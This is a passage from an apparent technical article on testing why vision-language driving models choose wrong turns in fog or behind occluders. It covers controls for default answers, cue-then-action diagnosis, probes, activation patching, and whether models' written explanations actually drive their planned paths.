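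The score also depends on what information the judge receives. For another question with the same right answer, a model advised slowing down or stopping for a truck. This response scored 86 points when the judge received only a scoring guide, the right answer and the model's answer. The score fell to 65 when the judge also received the question, and to 60 with a description of the object.

In DriveBench's multiple-choice questions, half of the points are for the explanation, but the judge never receives the image and can't check whether a car mentioned in the explanation exists. A model can therefore earn some of those points with a fluent but invented explanation. When evaluating wrong turns, it is safer to score the chosen direction by accuracy alone and to check the explanation separately against the video.

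### Defaults differ between kinds of question

Defaults other than "go straight" also matter on the road. *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on scenes that users of Li Auto's production cars recorded in 148 Chinese cities. The right answers come from what the drivers did. Before asking for an action, the researchers could add answered questions about the scene to the prompt as hints, such as whether construction blocks the lane ahead.

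According to their abstract, models lose an average of 3.3 points without vision input, 4.1 without language input and 8.0 without both. These inputs are written hints, and the three camera frames apparently stay in the prompt when the hints are removed. The models' accuracy of about 81% to 86% without hints is therefore not evidence that they can drive without images.

A case study of GPT-4.1 is more useful. It covers questions that the model answered correctly with the hints and wrongly without them. Without the hints, the model tended to stay in its current lane, even where construction blocked the way or the navigation called for a different lane. In one scene it chose to continue straight "because the road ahead is clear", although construction obstacles were in front of the car. At traffic lights, it tended to stop and wait. Where road markings mattered, it often changed lanes in the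 direction of the navigation instruction, even if it was already in the correct lane.

A model can therefore have several defaults, and a tester has to look for them separately in each kind of question. The case study doesn't show how common these defaults are, because Hao and colleagues picked the examples from cases GPT-4.1 got wrong.

### Do these results apply to larger and newer models?

The rates in these studies probably don't apply to the strongest models of late 2026. DriveBench's models date from 2024 or earlier, and the six models in the yes/no study are small. One sign of progress is that Gemma-4-12B nearly always declined to answer DriveAnswer's questions without images. GPT-5.6 Sol can't have earned its high score on GRAPE-Bench's natural clips by always choosing the same letter, which would score only 25%, but a run without the video would show how much of that score it could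 get from the wording alone.

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the video. GPT-4o was among the strongest models in DriveBench, yet black images didn't lower its accuracy on the movement questions. On negated weather questions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B beat the slightly larger LLaVA-OV by 29 points. A model that passes the test with black images may still guess in fog. Gemma-4-12B, a newer model, sometimes guessed on DriveAnswer when it had only part of the evidence.

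DriveBench may also understate the problem for turns, because Xie and colleagues left out scenes in which the direction of a turn depended on earlier frames, a faint turn signal or a partly hidden vehicle. Models are probably most likely to guess in those scenes. The only reliable way to tell whether a current model's answer depends on the video is to run the controls on that model, using clips like the one it got wrong.

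### What the controls mean for the two wrong turns

A bias toward going straight can't explain the two PVRBench errors, "Turn Left" behind an occluder and "Turn Right" in fog, because the correct answer both times was "Go Ahead". It would explain a model going straight where it should turn.

Always choosing the same direction can't explain both pictures, since one answer was left and the other right. But the answers could still come from always choosing the same option letter, if "Turn Left" in one question and "Turn Right" in the other had the same letter. The captions don't show the options, so the pictures can't rule this out. Shuffling the options would show whether the answer follows the letter.

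The tester should then ask the same question twice more, once without the video and once with a clip from another scene. If the answer is still "Turn Left", the wording may be the cause, but with three options a single match is quite likely to be coincidence. Repeating the test on several dozen clips makes it more reliable. With an open model, the tester can also compare the probability of each option. If "Turn Left" has a probability of 62% with the video and 60% without it, the video had very little influence on the answer.

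For left and right turns, mirroring the video is a better test than negating the question. The tester flips every frame horizontally, including the occluder, and asks again. The correct answer is still "Go Ahead". If the model's answer changes from "Turn Left" to "Turn Right", something in the video is influencing it, perhaps the occluder's side of the frame. If the model still answers "Turn Left", it is more likely giving a default answer. Mirroring works best on clips without readable signs or lane rules, because flipped text and traffic on the wrong side of the road could affect the answer in other ways.

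If "Turn Left" depends on the video in all of these tests, a default answer is no longer a good explanation. The next step is to find out whether the model missed the cues for going ahead or detected them and still answered "Turn Left".

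## Finding where the error arises between seeing and deciding

If a model chooses the right action on a clean clip but the wrong one on the degraded copy, and its answer depends on the video, it has probably either missed a cue or failed to act on one. A tester can often tell which by asking about the cue and the action separately, then asking about the action again with the cue written into the prompt. With an open model, the tester can also look for the cue in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes from the input.

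### Ask about the cue, then about the action

1. Choose clips on which the model picks the right action when the video is clean. Ask with the options in several orders and keep only the clips it gets right every time, which removes most lucky guesses.

2. Write a question about the cue that settles the action, such as whether the street continues beyond a parked van. Check that the model answers it correctly on the clean clip.

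3. On the degraded clip, ask the cue question and the action question in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the model's answer about the cue would become part of the prompt for the action.

4. Where the action is wrong, ask for it again with the true cue added as a sentence of text. Keep the degraded video in the prompt.

In this invented example, a model chose the right action on 200 clean clips. The table shows its answers on the degraded copies.

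| | Action right | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cue right | 120 | 30 |
| Cue wrong | 20 | 30 |

*Invented results for 200 degraded clips.*

The model chooses the wrong action on 60 clips, having missed the cue in 30 of them and reported it correctly in the other 30. When the tester adds the cue as text, the model chooses the right action on 24 of the clips where it had missed the cue, but on only 6 of those where it had reported it.

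| Cue question | Action with the cue as text | Clips | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 24 | Perception error |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Perception error, with a decision error behind it |
| Right | Right | 6 | Cue registered but not used |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | Decision error: wrong action drawn from a known cue |

*The 60 wrong actions from the invented example.*

Better perception alone would correct about 24 of the 60 errors and raise accuracy from 70% to 82%. Another 24 would remain even if the model detected every cue, because it still chooses the wrong action when the prompt states the cue. The two recovery rates, 80% and 20%, differ by 60 points with a margin of error of about 20, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

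The model chose the right action on 20 of the 50 clips where it missed the cue. That is 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The model may have used some other cue on those 20 clips, or it may have been lucky.

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer, so the tester should repeat step 4 with a true but irrelevant sentence of similar length. If 5 of the 30 clips recover after a remark about the colour of a building, the 6 recoveries in the third row are no evidence that the model had overlooked a cue it knew. The tester should also add the cue to the 140 clips with a right action, to check whether the extra text makes any of those answers wrong.

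### How the procedure can mislead

Asking a model about a cue can direct it to that cue. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a pedestrian from the activations of small VLMs. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, the classifiers did better on the language model's last layer than on its first. They suggest that the language model sharpened the cue because it had the question, which specified what to look for. A model asked "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" may therefore detect someone it would have missed when asked only what to do next, and a tester would then mistake a perception error for a failure to use the cue. Asking the model first to list everything in the scene that matters to its next move avoids this hint, although the model may leave out something it did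 detect.

The added text can give away the answer. For example, "The road ahead is clear, so the drone can continue" includes the decision, while "The van stands on the right, and the street continues behind it" leaves the model to choose. Hao and colleagues' written hints in DriveAction carry the same risk, since a statement that construction blocks the lane is almost an instruction to leave it. Giving the model the sentence without the video helps check for this. If it chooses the right action just as often, the recovery shows that it can act on a written cue, but not that it would act on the same cue in a clear image.

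The tester may also have picked the wrong cue. Suppose the model reports the van correctly but turns left because it has mistaken a shadow for a barrier. This would show up in the table as a decision error, even though the model misperceived something nobody asked about. To check the list of cues, the tester can give it to people who haven't seen the video and ask them to choose an action. If they can't choose the right one, the list is incomplete.

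Lucky guesses on the cue question can distort the diagnosis most. If the question has a yes/no answer and the model guesses whenever it hasn't registered the cue, about half its guesses will be right, so 50 wrong answers imply about 50 lucky ones. If the lucky clips have the same mix of actions as the unlucky ones (20 right, 30 wrong), they account for all 30 clips with a right cue and a wrong action, and the supposed decision errors are really failures to register the cue. The tester needs step 4 to rule this out. In the invented example, text corrected the action in 24 of the 30 unlucky clips with wrong actions, so it should have corrected about 24 of the 30 lucky ones too, but it corrected only 6.

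### Does a gap between perception and hazard scores show a reasoning failure?

Published benchmarks rarely include questions about both the cue and the action in the same image, but some have separate scores for perception and judgment. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar sort their yes/no questions by type. Perception questions cover things such as traffic lights and pedestrians, scene questions cover the road and lighting, action questions cover what the driver should do, and hazard questions cover whether something is a safety risk.

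| Model | Junctions: perception | Junctions: scene | Junctions: action | Junctions: hazard | Weather: perception | Weather: action | Weather: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 82.1% | 77.1% | 51.9% | 34.0% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 43.0% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 78.3% | 82.0% | 61.6% | 38.1% | 65.2% | 73.7% | 66.3% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 85.5% | 77.7% | 67.1% | 47.7% | 61.1% | 78.4% | 59.2% |
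| LLaVA-OV 8B | 87.0% | 88.9% | 57.1% | 52.7% | 72.3% | 77.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.0% | 88.7% | 71.0% | 56.6% | 71.0% | 78.4% | 71.3% |
| InternVL3 8B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 67.3% | 80.9% | 70.6% | 79.7% | 72.8% |

*Accuracy by type of question at junctions and in bad weather.*

At junctions, the six models score between 77% and 89% on perception and scene questions. On hazards, their scores range from 34.0% (Moondream) to 80.9% (InternVL3). The paper concludes that current VLMs are much better at seeing a scene than at reasoning about what it means for driving.

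The weather results don't fit that conclusion. On the weather set, all six models score higher on action questions than on perception, and four score at least as high on hazards as on perception. A general weakness in reasoning should lower scores on both sets. More likely, the junction hazard questions are unusually hard, or something is odd about their answers.

Moondream, PaliGemma and SmolVLM score below 50% on junction hazard questions, which is worse than random guessing. A model that sees the scene but can't reason about it should score about 50%, unless it favours one answer and the other is usually right. Moondream does favour "yes" at junctions, where it is right on 85.0% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and 45.5% of those whose answer is "no". But even if the right answer to every hazard question were "no", those rates would give it 45.5%, not the 34.0% it scored, so its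 bias must be stronger on hazard questions than on the rest. PaliGemma and SmolVLM show almost no overall bias at junctions. The paper doesn't give the share of "yes" answers among hazard questions, which would help explain these scores.

The labels are another possible cause. Software generated them by applying rules to annotations, such as the positions of objects and whether something partly hides them. If a rule counts every pedestrian near the junction as a hazard, a model that sensibly ignores someone walking away from the road is marked wrong.

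The questions may also require the model to see different things. A model can recognise a traffic light but miss a cyclist half hidden by a van, and the hazard question may depend only on the cyclist.

The best evidence for a problem beyond perception comes from comparing Qwen2.5-VL with InternVL3. Their perception scores are almost equal, at 87.0% and 86.7%, but InternVL3 scores 80.9% on hazards, 24 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL. That hazard score also suggests that the labels are not arbitrary. But the difference could come from a bias towards one answer, or from better detection of small objects that the perception questions don't cover.

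The cue-then-action procedure would help settle this. For each hazard question, the tester asks the model about the relevant cues in the same image, then asks the hazard question again with those cues supplied as text. If Moondream's score rises from 34.0% to around 80%, the model was missing the cues. If the score hardly changes, the fault lies in the model's judgment, its bias or the labels. The labels can be checked by having people answer the same questions from the images.

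### Probes: looking for the cue in the activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the scene from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the probe can distinguish a left blinker from a right one in scenes it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information in a simple form.

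Theodoridis and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one way, such as which of a truck's blinkers is on. They placed the truck or other object 5 to 50 metres away and ran the images through five models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two versions. They then trained probes on each layer and tested the probes on a different simulated town.

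At 5 metres, InternVL3.5's answers about the blinker were close to guessing, while a probe on its last layer was almost perfect. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, and use "perceptual failure" for cases where the probe fails too. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), which applies probes to charts, makes a similar distinction between perceptual and "extraction" failures.

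The blinker result shows that the question-based procedure can misclassify errors. A tester who asked InternVL3.5 which blinker was on would get a wrong answer and record a perception error, although the information had reached the last layer. Adding the cue as text would probably correct the action, which would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis. So the 24 "perception errors" in the invented example could include cases where the model encoded the cue but couldn't put it into words.

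A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. To test this, Theodoridis and colleagues added the direction a probe had learned to a model's activations while it described an image. In one example, the truck's left blinker became its right blinker in the description, and the rest stayed much the same. This is better evidence that the model can use that direction, but the method didn't work for which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing.

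A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the vision encoder's output over the whole image, probes could hardly tell the blinkers apart, because this averaging removed the positions that distinguish left from right. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, probes at 5 metres covered about 85% of the distance from guessing to perfect for Ovis2.5, and 73% for Qwen3-VL. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) gives the same warning about probes on averaged features.

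At 20 metres or more, even the separate averages contained too little information to identify the blinker, which looks like a real loss of signal in the vision encoder. The researchers had made sure the weather didn't hide the object much in these images, so in fog the limit would probably be at a shorter distance.

Fog can also make a probe fail by shifting the activations, even if they still contain the cue. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models under 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, including fog and snow. Rescaling the corrupted activations to match the average and spread of clean ones restored most of the accuracy a probe had lost, but none of the accuracy lost in the model's own answers. It is therefore best to train a diagnostic probe on both foggy and clear clips, and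 not to take its recovery as a sign that the model has recovered.

A probe also has to target the fact that the decision depends on. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much six VLMs' outputs changed. On 83 questions where the blur had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL, probes on the models' vision encoders told blurred from clean images 72% to 79% of the time. The models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of those questions. Zhang concludes that the encoders carry the information and the language models don't use it.

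The data don't fully support that conclusion. The probes detected blur, and a model can register that an image is blurred without registering what the blur hides. Leaving the answer unchanged is also correct if the object is still recognisable. Zhang subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy to measure the disconnect, and gets 66 to 71 points. But a probe that detected nothing would still be right half the time, so with 6% of answers changed, the same subtraction would give 44 points. A study of wrong turns would need a probe for the cue itself, such as whether the street continues ahead.

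### Attention maps

Language models use attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, the model calculates a weight for every earlier token, and researchers often draw the weights on visual tokens as a heat map over the image. A bright patch on the brake lights seems to show that the model used them.

However, a high weight shows only that information could flow from that patch, not that it changed the answer. Theodoridis and colleagues cite two studies in which VLMs often gave high weights to the correct region but still answered wrongly. Such a map would fit a perception error, an unused cue or a decision error.

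Ranking layers by attention can also identify the wrong ones. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) measures how much each layer contributes to an answer by swapping in visual activations from a second image that has a different correct answer. For Qwen3-VL-4B, this method identified layers 13 and 15 as the main contributors, whereas one attention ranking picked 8 and 15 and another picked 17 and 18. When the researchers stored visual activations at very low precision, accuracy fell less if they protected the layers identified by swapping.

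Even when attention is not involved, the position of a part of the vision encoder's output is an uncertain guide to its effect on the answer. *Where To Look?* (2026) found that the correlation between position in the image and effect on the answer ranged from −0.02 to 0.09 across four VLMs. The model's information about a car's brake lights may therefore not be in the patch that covers them.

### Replacing degraded activations with clean ones

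Activation patching tests cause and effect directly. The tester runs the model on the clean clip and saves the activations at one layer, then runs it on the degraded clip, replaces some of that layer's activations with the saved ones, and lets the later layers continue. If the answer changes from "keep lane" back to "slow down", replacing those activations was enough to correct the answer.

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, tested seven models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on blurred, noisy and darkened photographs. They used questions that a model got right on the clean photograph and wrong on the degraded one. Replacing all the visual tokens with those from the clean photograph in the first layer tested restored 92% to 100% of the right answers. Doing the same in the last layer tested restored at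 most 2%.

The high figure for early layers is little help in finding the cause of an error, because replacing every visual token at the start is almost the same as showing the model the clean photograph. The decline in later layers is more informative. The repair lost half of its effect at a point about 31% to 55% of the way through the language model, depending on the model. By then, the answer depended mainly on the tokens for the question and the options. Restoring only those tokens in the last layer tested brought back 99% to 100% of the answers.

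*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the text-token activations at every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B while the model received random noise as its image input. The model still answered correctly in 82% to 96% of cases on real photographs.

Probes could still read the information from the visual tokens in later layers, where replacing those tokens no longer changed the answer. A probe can therefore find the brake lights in a layer where they no longer affect the answer. To test whether the model had the cue when it could still affect the answer, the tester should probe the visual tokens in the layers before replacement stops having an effect and the text tokens in the layers after.

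Replacing a few tokens at a time gives a more precise diagnosis. Bhutani and colleagues ranked the visual tokens by how strongly each should push the model towards its clean answer. In the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5, replacing about 15 of the 576 tokens, chosen by rank, achieved half of the full repair, compared with about 127 chosen at random. If restoring a handful of tokens brings back "slow down", the fault probably lies in what fog did to those tokens.

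Piórczyński and colleagues found that the damage was more spread out. No small group of patches accounted for a disproportionate share of it, and replacing the output of a single component of the vision encoder recovered at most about half of the lost accuracy, with one exception. Their models were smaller and their corruptions more varied than those of Bhutani and colleagues, who also ranked tokens separately for each question. That ranking may find a few tokens that matter to one answer even when the damage covers the whole image, so a tester can't assume that fog affects a model at a single point.

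The tester should also run the swap in reverse, putting foggy activations into the clean run. If clean activations repair the answer but foggy ones don't break it, the model probably represents the cue in more than one place.

Tests for direction errors also need to rule out attention heads (the units that compute attention weights) that simply favour one answer, such as "left". *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) takes pairs of images with different right answers and replaces a head's output on one image with its output on the other. Each image serves once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one, so that a biased head isn't mistaken for one that carries the direction. Several heads in the language model had a strong influence, while the signal in the vision encoder was weak and diffuse. This suggests that the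 full model computes direction largely in its language component, from position information that the encoder has spread over many tokens.

Patching requires an open model, as well as clean and degraded versions of the same frames at the same resolution, so that each clean token has a counterpart. It therefore can't be applied to footage of real fog. Layers identified using one-letter answers may also be the wrong ones to examine in a model that writes out its reasoning. In *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?*, Qwen3.5-4B no longer needed its visual tokens after the first 16 of its 32 layers when it gave a short answer. When it wrote out solutions to maths problems, removing the visual tokens at that point lowered its accuracy by 18 points.

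### What the rival explanations predict

Errors on "Turn Left" and "Turn Right" have at least four possible explanations. The fog or occluder may have removed the signal. The model may have given bad frames as much weight as good ones. It may have fallen back on a language prior. Or it may be weak at spatial reasoning and unable to convert what it saw into a direction.

| Explanation | Cue question on the degraded clip | Action with the cue as text | Most telling further test |
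|---|---|---|---|
| Lost signal | Wrong | Usually right | A probe trained on foggy clips can't find the cue |
| Equal trust in bad frames | Often wrong, but right with the good frames alone | Often right | Removing the bad frames restores the action |
| Language prior | May be right | Right only if the text outweighs the prior | The wrong action is the one the model prefers without the video |
| Weak spatial reasoning | Right about objects, wrong about directions | Wrong if the text gives positions, right if it gives the direction | Errors also occur on clean clips with a similar layout |

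*Predictions for clips that the model answered correctly when clean.*

Equal trust has the least direct evidence of the explanations, although methods that weight frames by reliability are based on it. It is easy to test when only some frames are bad. Suppose fog covers 16 of 32 frames. If the model is wrong with all 32 but right with only the 16 clear ones, the clear frames contained enough evidence and adding the foggy ones caused the error. If replacing the foggy frames with plain grey also corrects the answer, something in them misled the model, such as a reflection that resembled an obstacle. When fog covers the whole clip, there are no good frames to prefer, so equal trust is a less natural explanation for "Turn Right" than for an error caused by a briefly passing occluder.

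Researchers can examine the effect of the language prior more closely in an open model. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives a model the same altered image with two prompts, one for the colour in the picture and one for the usual colour. Swapping activations between the two runs identifies the components that determine whether the model follows the image or the prior. A driving version could use one prompt about where the road in the image goes and another about where such roads usually go.

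A robotics study supports weak spatial reasoning as a source of error. In *ActionEQA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 34 VLMs two images of a robot arm and asked what action happened between them. On one set of recordings, GPT-4.1 was right 71.6% of the time when the four options were everyday descriptions, such as putting an object on a shelf. When the options were movements and rotations along labelled axes, it scored 26.0%, about the same as guessing, while people scored 95.7%. The images were not degraded, and Bao and colleagues had removed blurry and badly lit ones. A robot arm is very different from a drone over a street, but the result shows that a model can recognise what happened and still be unable to express it as a direction.

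If a model answered a clip correctly when it was clean, a fixed prior or spatial weakness can't fully explain its error on the degraded version, because either would have been present in both cases. Step 1 of the procedure therefore removes many errors caused by priors or spatial weaknesses. This is appropriate for isolating the effect of fog, but it means the proportions in the worked example don't apply to all of a model's wrong turns.

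The explanations can also combine, and then no single test will separate them. Suppose that without any video, a model assigns "turn left" three times the probability of "go ahead". A clean clip favours "go ahead" by a factor of 10, so the model correctly chooses "go ahead", at odds of 10 to 3. In fog, the clip favours "go ahead" by only a factor of 2, so the model chooses "turn left", at odds of 3 to 2. Without its prior preference for "turn left", the model would have answered correctly even in fog.

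Real models may not combine evidence this neatly, but the example shows how a diagnosis can go wrong. The answer recovers whether a tester clears the fog or neutralises the prior, perhaps by rewording the question. A tester who tries only the first will therefore blame the lost signal, while one who tries only the second will blame the prior. Measuring the probability of each option without the video, and then at several strengths of fog, would show that both contribute.

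## Using the model's stated reasoning as evidence

When a model answers "Turn Left" in fog, it often explains its answer, for example with "a wall blocks the road ahead". Explanations are quick to collect and may show which stage failed. If there is no wall, the model seems to have made a perception error. If the explanation describes an open road but still concludes "turn left", a decision error seems more likely.

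Both readings assume that the explanation reflects how the model produced the answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. A model can have either without the other. For example, writing a sentence before planning a path gives the model more tokens to compute with, so the path may improve even if the sentence is irrelevant.

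A model's explanation can have influenced its answer only if the model wrote the explanation first, and even then it may not have.

### How degradation changes Alpamayo's explanations

*Lost in Fog* compared Alpamayo R1's explanation and 64-point path on clean images with those under each of eight degradations, using 1,996 clips for a total of 15,968 clean-degraded pairs. It counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed from the clean version.

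They also measured path error, which is the average distance between the planned path and the one the car took, and path deviation, which compares the path planned from degraded images with the path planned from clean ones.

| Degradation | Explanations changed | Rise in average path error | Clips with a path deviation over 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 0.06 m | 18.1% |
| Noise, level 10 | 18.1% | 0.01 m | 18.8% |
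| Overexposure | 31.9% | 0.06 m | 34.7% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 0.09 m | 47.3% |
| Noise, level 30 | 35.0% | 0.07 m | 48.5% |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 0.05 m | 51.7% |
| Noise, level 50 | 45.4% | 0.15 m | 61.0% |
| Noise, level 70 | 52.7% | 0.30 m | 70.6% |

*Results for Alpamayo R1. The average path error on clean images is 2.00 metres.*

Heavy fog changed a third of the explanations but raised the average path error by only 0.09 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj estimate visibility at about 100 metres in heavy fog and 500 metres in light fog. These figures are rough, because the standard fog formula requires a fivefold difference in the coefficient for a fivefold difference in visibility, and their coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3.

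Some of the changed explanations probably have little to do with the degradation. The weakest noise changed 18.1% of explanations, although its effect on path error was too small to distinguish from chance. Alpamayo samples its words partly at random, so a tiny shift in their probabilities can change an explanation. Running the clean clips twice with different random seeds would show how often explanations change without degradation, but the paper does not include this comparison.

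Few of the changed explanations seem to be harmless rewordings. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that 98.9% of them had a different action word or referred to a different object. Some of these changes may still not matter, for example if the model cites a red light instead of the car stopped at it.

In one example that clearly matters, the model wrote "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" on the clean images, but "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention" on the degraded ones. The new explanation suggests that the model lost track of the car in front, which would be a perception error. But it could also have detected the car and not mentioned it, so a tester should still ask it directly whether there is a vehicle ahead.

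The example fits a wider pattern. Clips in which the model's explanation on clean images was about following a vehicle had the lowest path error on those images, 1.75 metres, and one of the largest increases when the images were degraded, up to 0.34 metres.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that the model makes such claims with "essentially identical confidence" on clean and degraded images. They give no figures, so they are probably describing the wording. The model's internal probabilities might still differ, but results from Mammen and colleagues suggest these are a weak warning too. They tested how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On questions about multi-camera driving scenes, fog lowered this separation from 67.0% to 61.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. For Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of the model, it was about 52% with or without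 fog.

### How large is a deviation of 21.8 metres?

The main result of *Lost in Fog* is that the path deviates by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changes, and by 4.1 metres when it stays the same. That sounds like a car leaving the road, but these are not distances between two positions of the car. The paper defines the deviation as the norm of the difference between two whole paths:

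D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

Here d₁ is the distance between the two paths at the first point, d₂ is the distance at the second, and so on. If the paths are the same distance r apart at all 64 points, D is √64 × r, or 8r. A deviation of 5 metres therefore means the paths are typically (root-mean-square) about 0.6 metres apart at each point. For the deviations of 21.8 and 4.1 metres, the typical distances are about 2.7 and 0.5 metres.

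The reported path errors support this reading. At any point, the distance between two planned paths can't exceed the sum of their distances from the recorded path. The average error is 2.00 metres on clean images and about 2.10 on degraded ones, so the two planned paths can be at most 4.1 metres apart on average. The average deviation over all 15,968 pairs is 10.2 metres, so it can't be an average distance per point. Dividing it by 8 gives about 1.3 metres, which is within the 4.1-metre limit.

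Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat a deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough for "multi-lane departure at highway speeds". That would be true if the car were 5 metres to the side of its intended position. But under their definition, if the gap between the paths grows steadily from zero, a deviation of 5 metres means a gap of only about 1.1 metres at the end of the 6.4 seconds, and a lane is roughly 3.5 metres wide. The gap may also be along the road rather than across it, which would mean a speed difference of about 0.6 km/h.

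Under the same assumption, a deviation of 21.8 metres means a final gap of about 4.7 metres. A sideways gap of that size would put the car in another lane, while a lengthwise gap would only mean that the car was travelling about 2.7 km/h faster or slower. A tester should therefore report the two separately.

A large deviation also doesn't mean that the new path is worse. In heavy fog, even if the clips with changed explanations accounted for the whole increase in path error, their error would have risen by only about 0.27 metres on average. Most of the movement away from the clean path didn't take the car further from the recorded one.

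### A changed explanation as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested whether a changed explanation could serve as an alarm for deviations above 5 metres. In heavy fog, 84.1% of the alarms were correct (precision), and the alarms caught 60% of the large deviations (recall).

| | Deviation over 5 m | Deviation of 5 m or less |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation changed (alarm) | 284 | 54 |
| Explanation unchanged (no alarm) | 189 | 473 |

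*Results in heavy fog, converted to 1,000 clips.*

The precision looks good partly because large deviations are so common in this test. An alarm that went off on every clip would be right 47.3% of the time. If only 50 of 1,000 clips had large deviations, the tested alarm, with its recall and false-alarm rate unchanged, would give 30 correct alarms and about 97 false ones, and its precision would fall to about 24%.

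The alarm also works less well when the images are worse. With the weakest noise, it caught 78.7% of the large deviations and went off on 4.1% of the other clips. With the strongest, it caught 63.3% and went off on 27.1%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest, without testing it, that as the images get worse, the language model relies more on its language prior and writes fluent, familiar sentences, while the degraded images affect the path more directly.

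This alarm requires a clean copy of the scene for comparison, which a car driving in fog doesn't have. A tester has one but can compare the two paths directly to see whether they differ, without using the explanation.

The paper proposes two untested substitutes for use while driving. One is to compare explanations from one moment to the next and look for abrupt changes, although an explanation should change abruptly when a light turns green. The other is to train a small classifier to predict large deviations using only the explanation. Speed is also an obstacle, because each run of the model took 8 to 15 seconds on the hardware used.

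### Does the explanation control the path?

The explanation and the path could change together without one causing the other, because fog can affect Alpamayo's action decoder through the image tokens as well as through the text. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link "correlational rather than causal". Their correlation of 0.99 across the eight degradations doesn't show causation, because a stronger degradation would raise both figures whether or not the explanation affects the path.

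Resetting a single random seed before each run may also have created part of the link between the explanation and the path. If Alpamayo's choice of words and its action decoder's random starting sequence draw on the same stream of random numbers, a longer or shorter explanation uses a different amount of that stream, and the decoder starts from a different sequence. The path would then change even if neither the fog nor the meaning of the explanation had affected it. When the explanation is identical word for word, the starting sequence is the same too.

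This would help explain why paths moved so much while their average error hardly rose, because a new random start tends to give a different path of similar quality. Giving the decoder its own fixed seed would remove the problem.

Switching the explanations off is closer to a causal test. Across the clean and degraded conditions, the average path error was 2.06 metres with explanations and 2.33 without. The benefit was no larger in heavy fog (0.25 metres) than on clean images (0.30), so explanations don't seem to help more when visibility is poor. They helped most with lane changes, where they reduced the error by 0.91 metres.

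However, Priyadershi and Frtunikj switched the explanations off by limiting the model to one token of text instead of 512. This removes the content of the explanation, but it also removes computation and puts the model in a situation that was rare in its training. They acknowledge this and suggest replacing the explanation with meaningless text of the same length. If the error stayed at 2.06 metres with this replacement, the content of the explanation wouldn't matter.

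*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) instead trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Models trained without the reasoning scored almost as well on planning, while leaving out information about the car's own motion and its route lowered the scores sharply. The extra error in Alpamayo may therefore come partly from interrupting a model trained to write its reasoning.

A more direct test is to rewrite the model's explanation and keep the images the same. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving VLAs, including Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. For example, they changed an explanation for nudging left around a truck on the right into one for nudging right around a truck on the left. In other runs, they negated the decision, used a decision from another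 scene, deleted the text, or replaced it with meaningless tokens of the same length.

Any change of wording might move the path a little, so they also made a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of meaning = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

If reversing the decision moved the path by 0.5 metres and the paraphrase moved it by 0.4, only 0.1 metres would be due to the meaning. Manalu and colleagues also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the camera images. Changing the meaning of the explanation had a small effect by comparison, across models and benchmarks.

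Blanking the cameras is a demanding comparison because it removes all visual input. The average effect could also be small even if the explanation matters a lot in a few clips. A driving model also shouldn't always follow its text. If a pedestrian is plainly visible, it is safer to ignore an inserted sentence saying the road is clear. The text might have more influence in fog, when the images give less information. Repeating the edits on clean-degraded pairs would test this.

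In another kind of test, Manalu and colleagues took an object that a model's explanation had cited, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every frame. The model then wrote a new explanation and planned a new path. If both change, the truck probably mattered to both. If only the explanation changes, the truck was probably not the reason for the path. The object has to be fully erased, so they discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. From both kinds of test, they conclude that the explanations are only weakly coupled to the driving.

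The evidence against taking explanations at face value is therefore stronger than the correlation in *Lost in Fog* suggests, but it comes mostly from VLAs. The written reasoning may have more influence on the answer in a VLM that reasons in text before picking an option, and a tester can check this with the same kinds of edits.

### Explanations scored by another model

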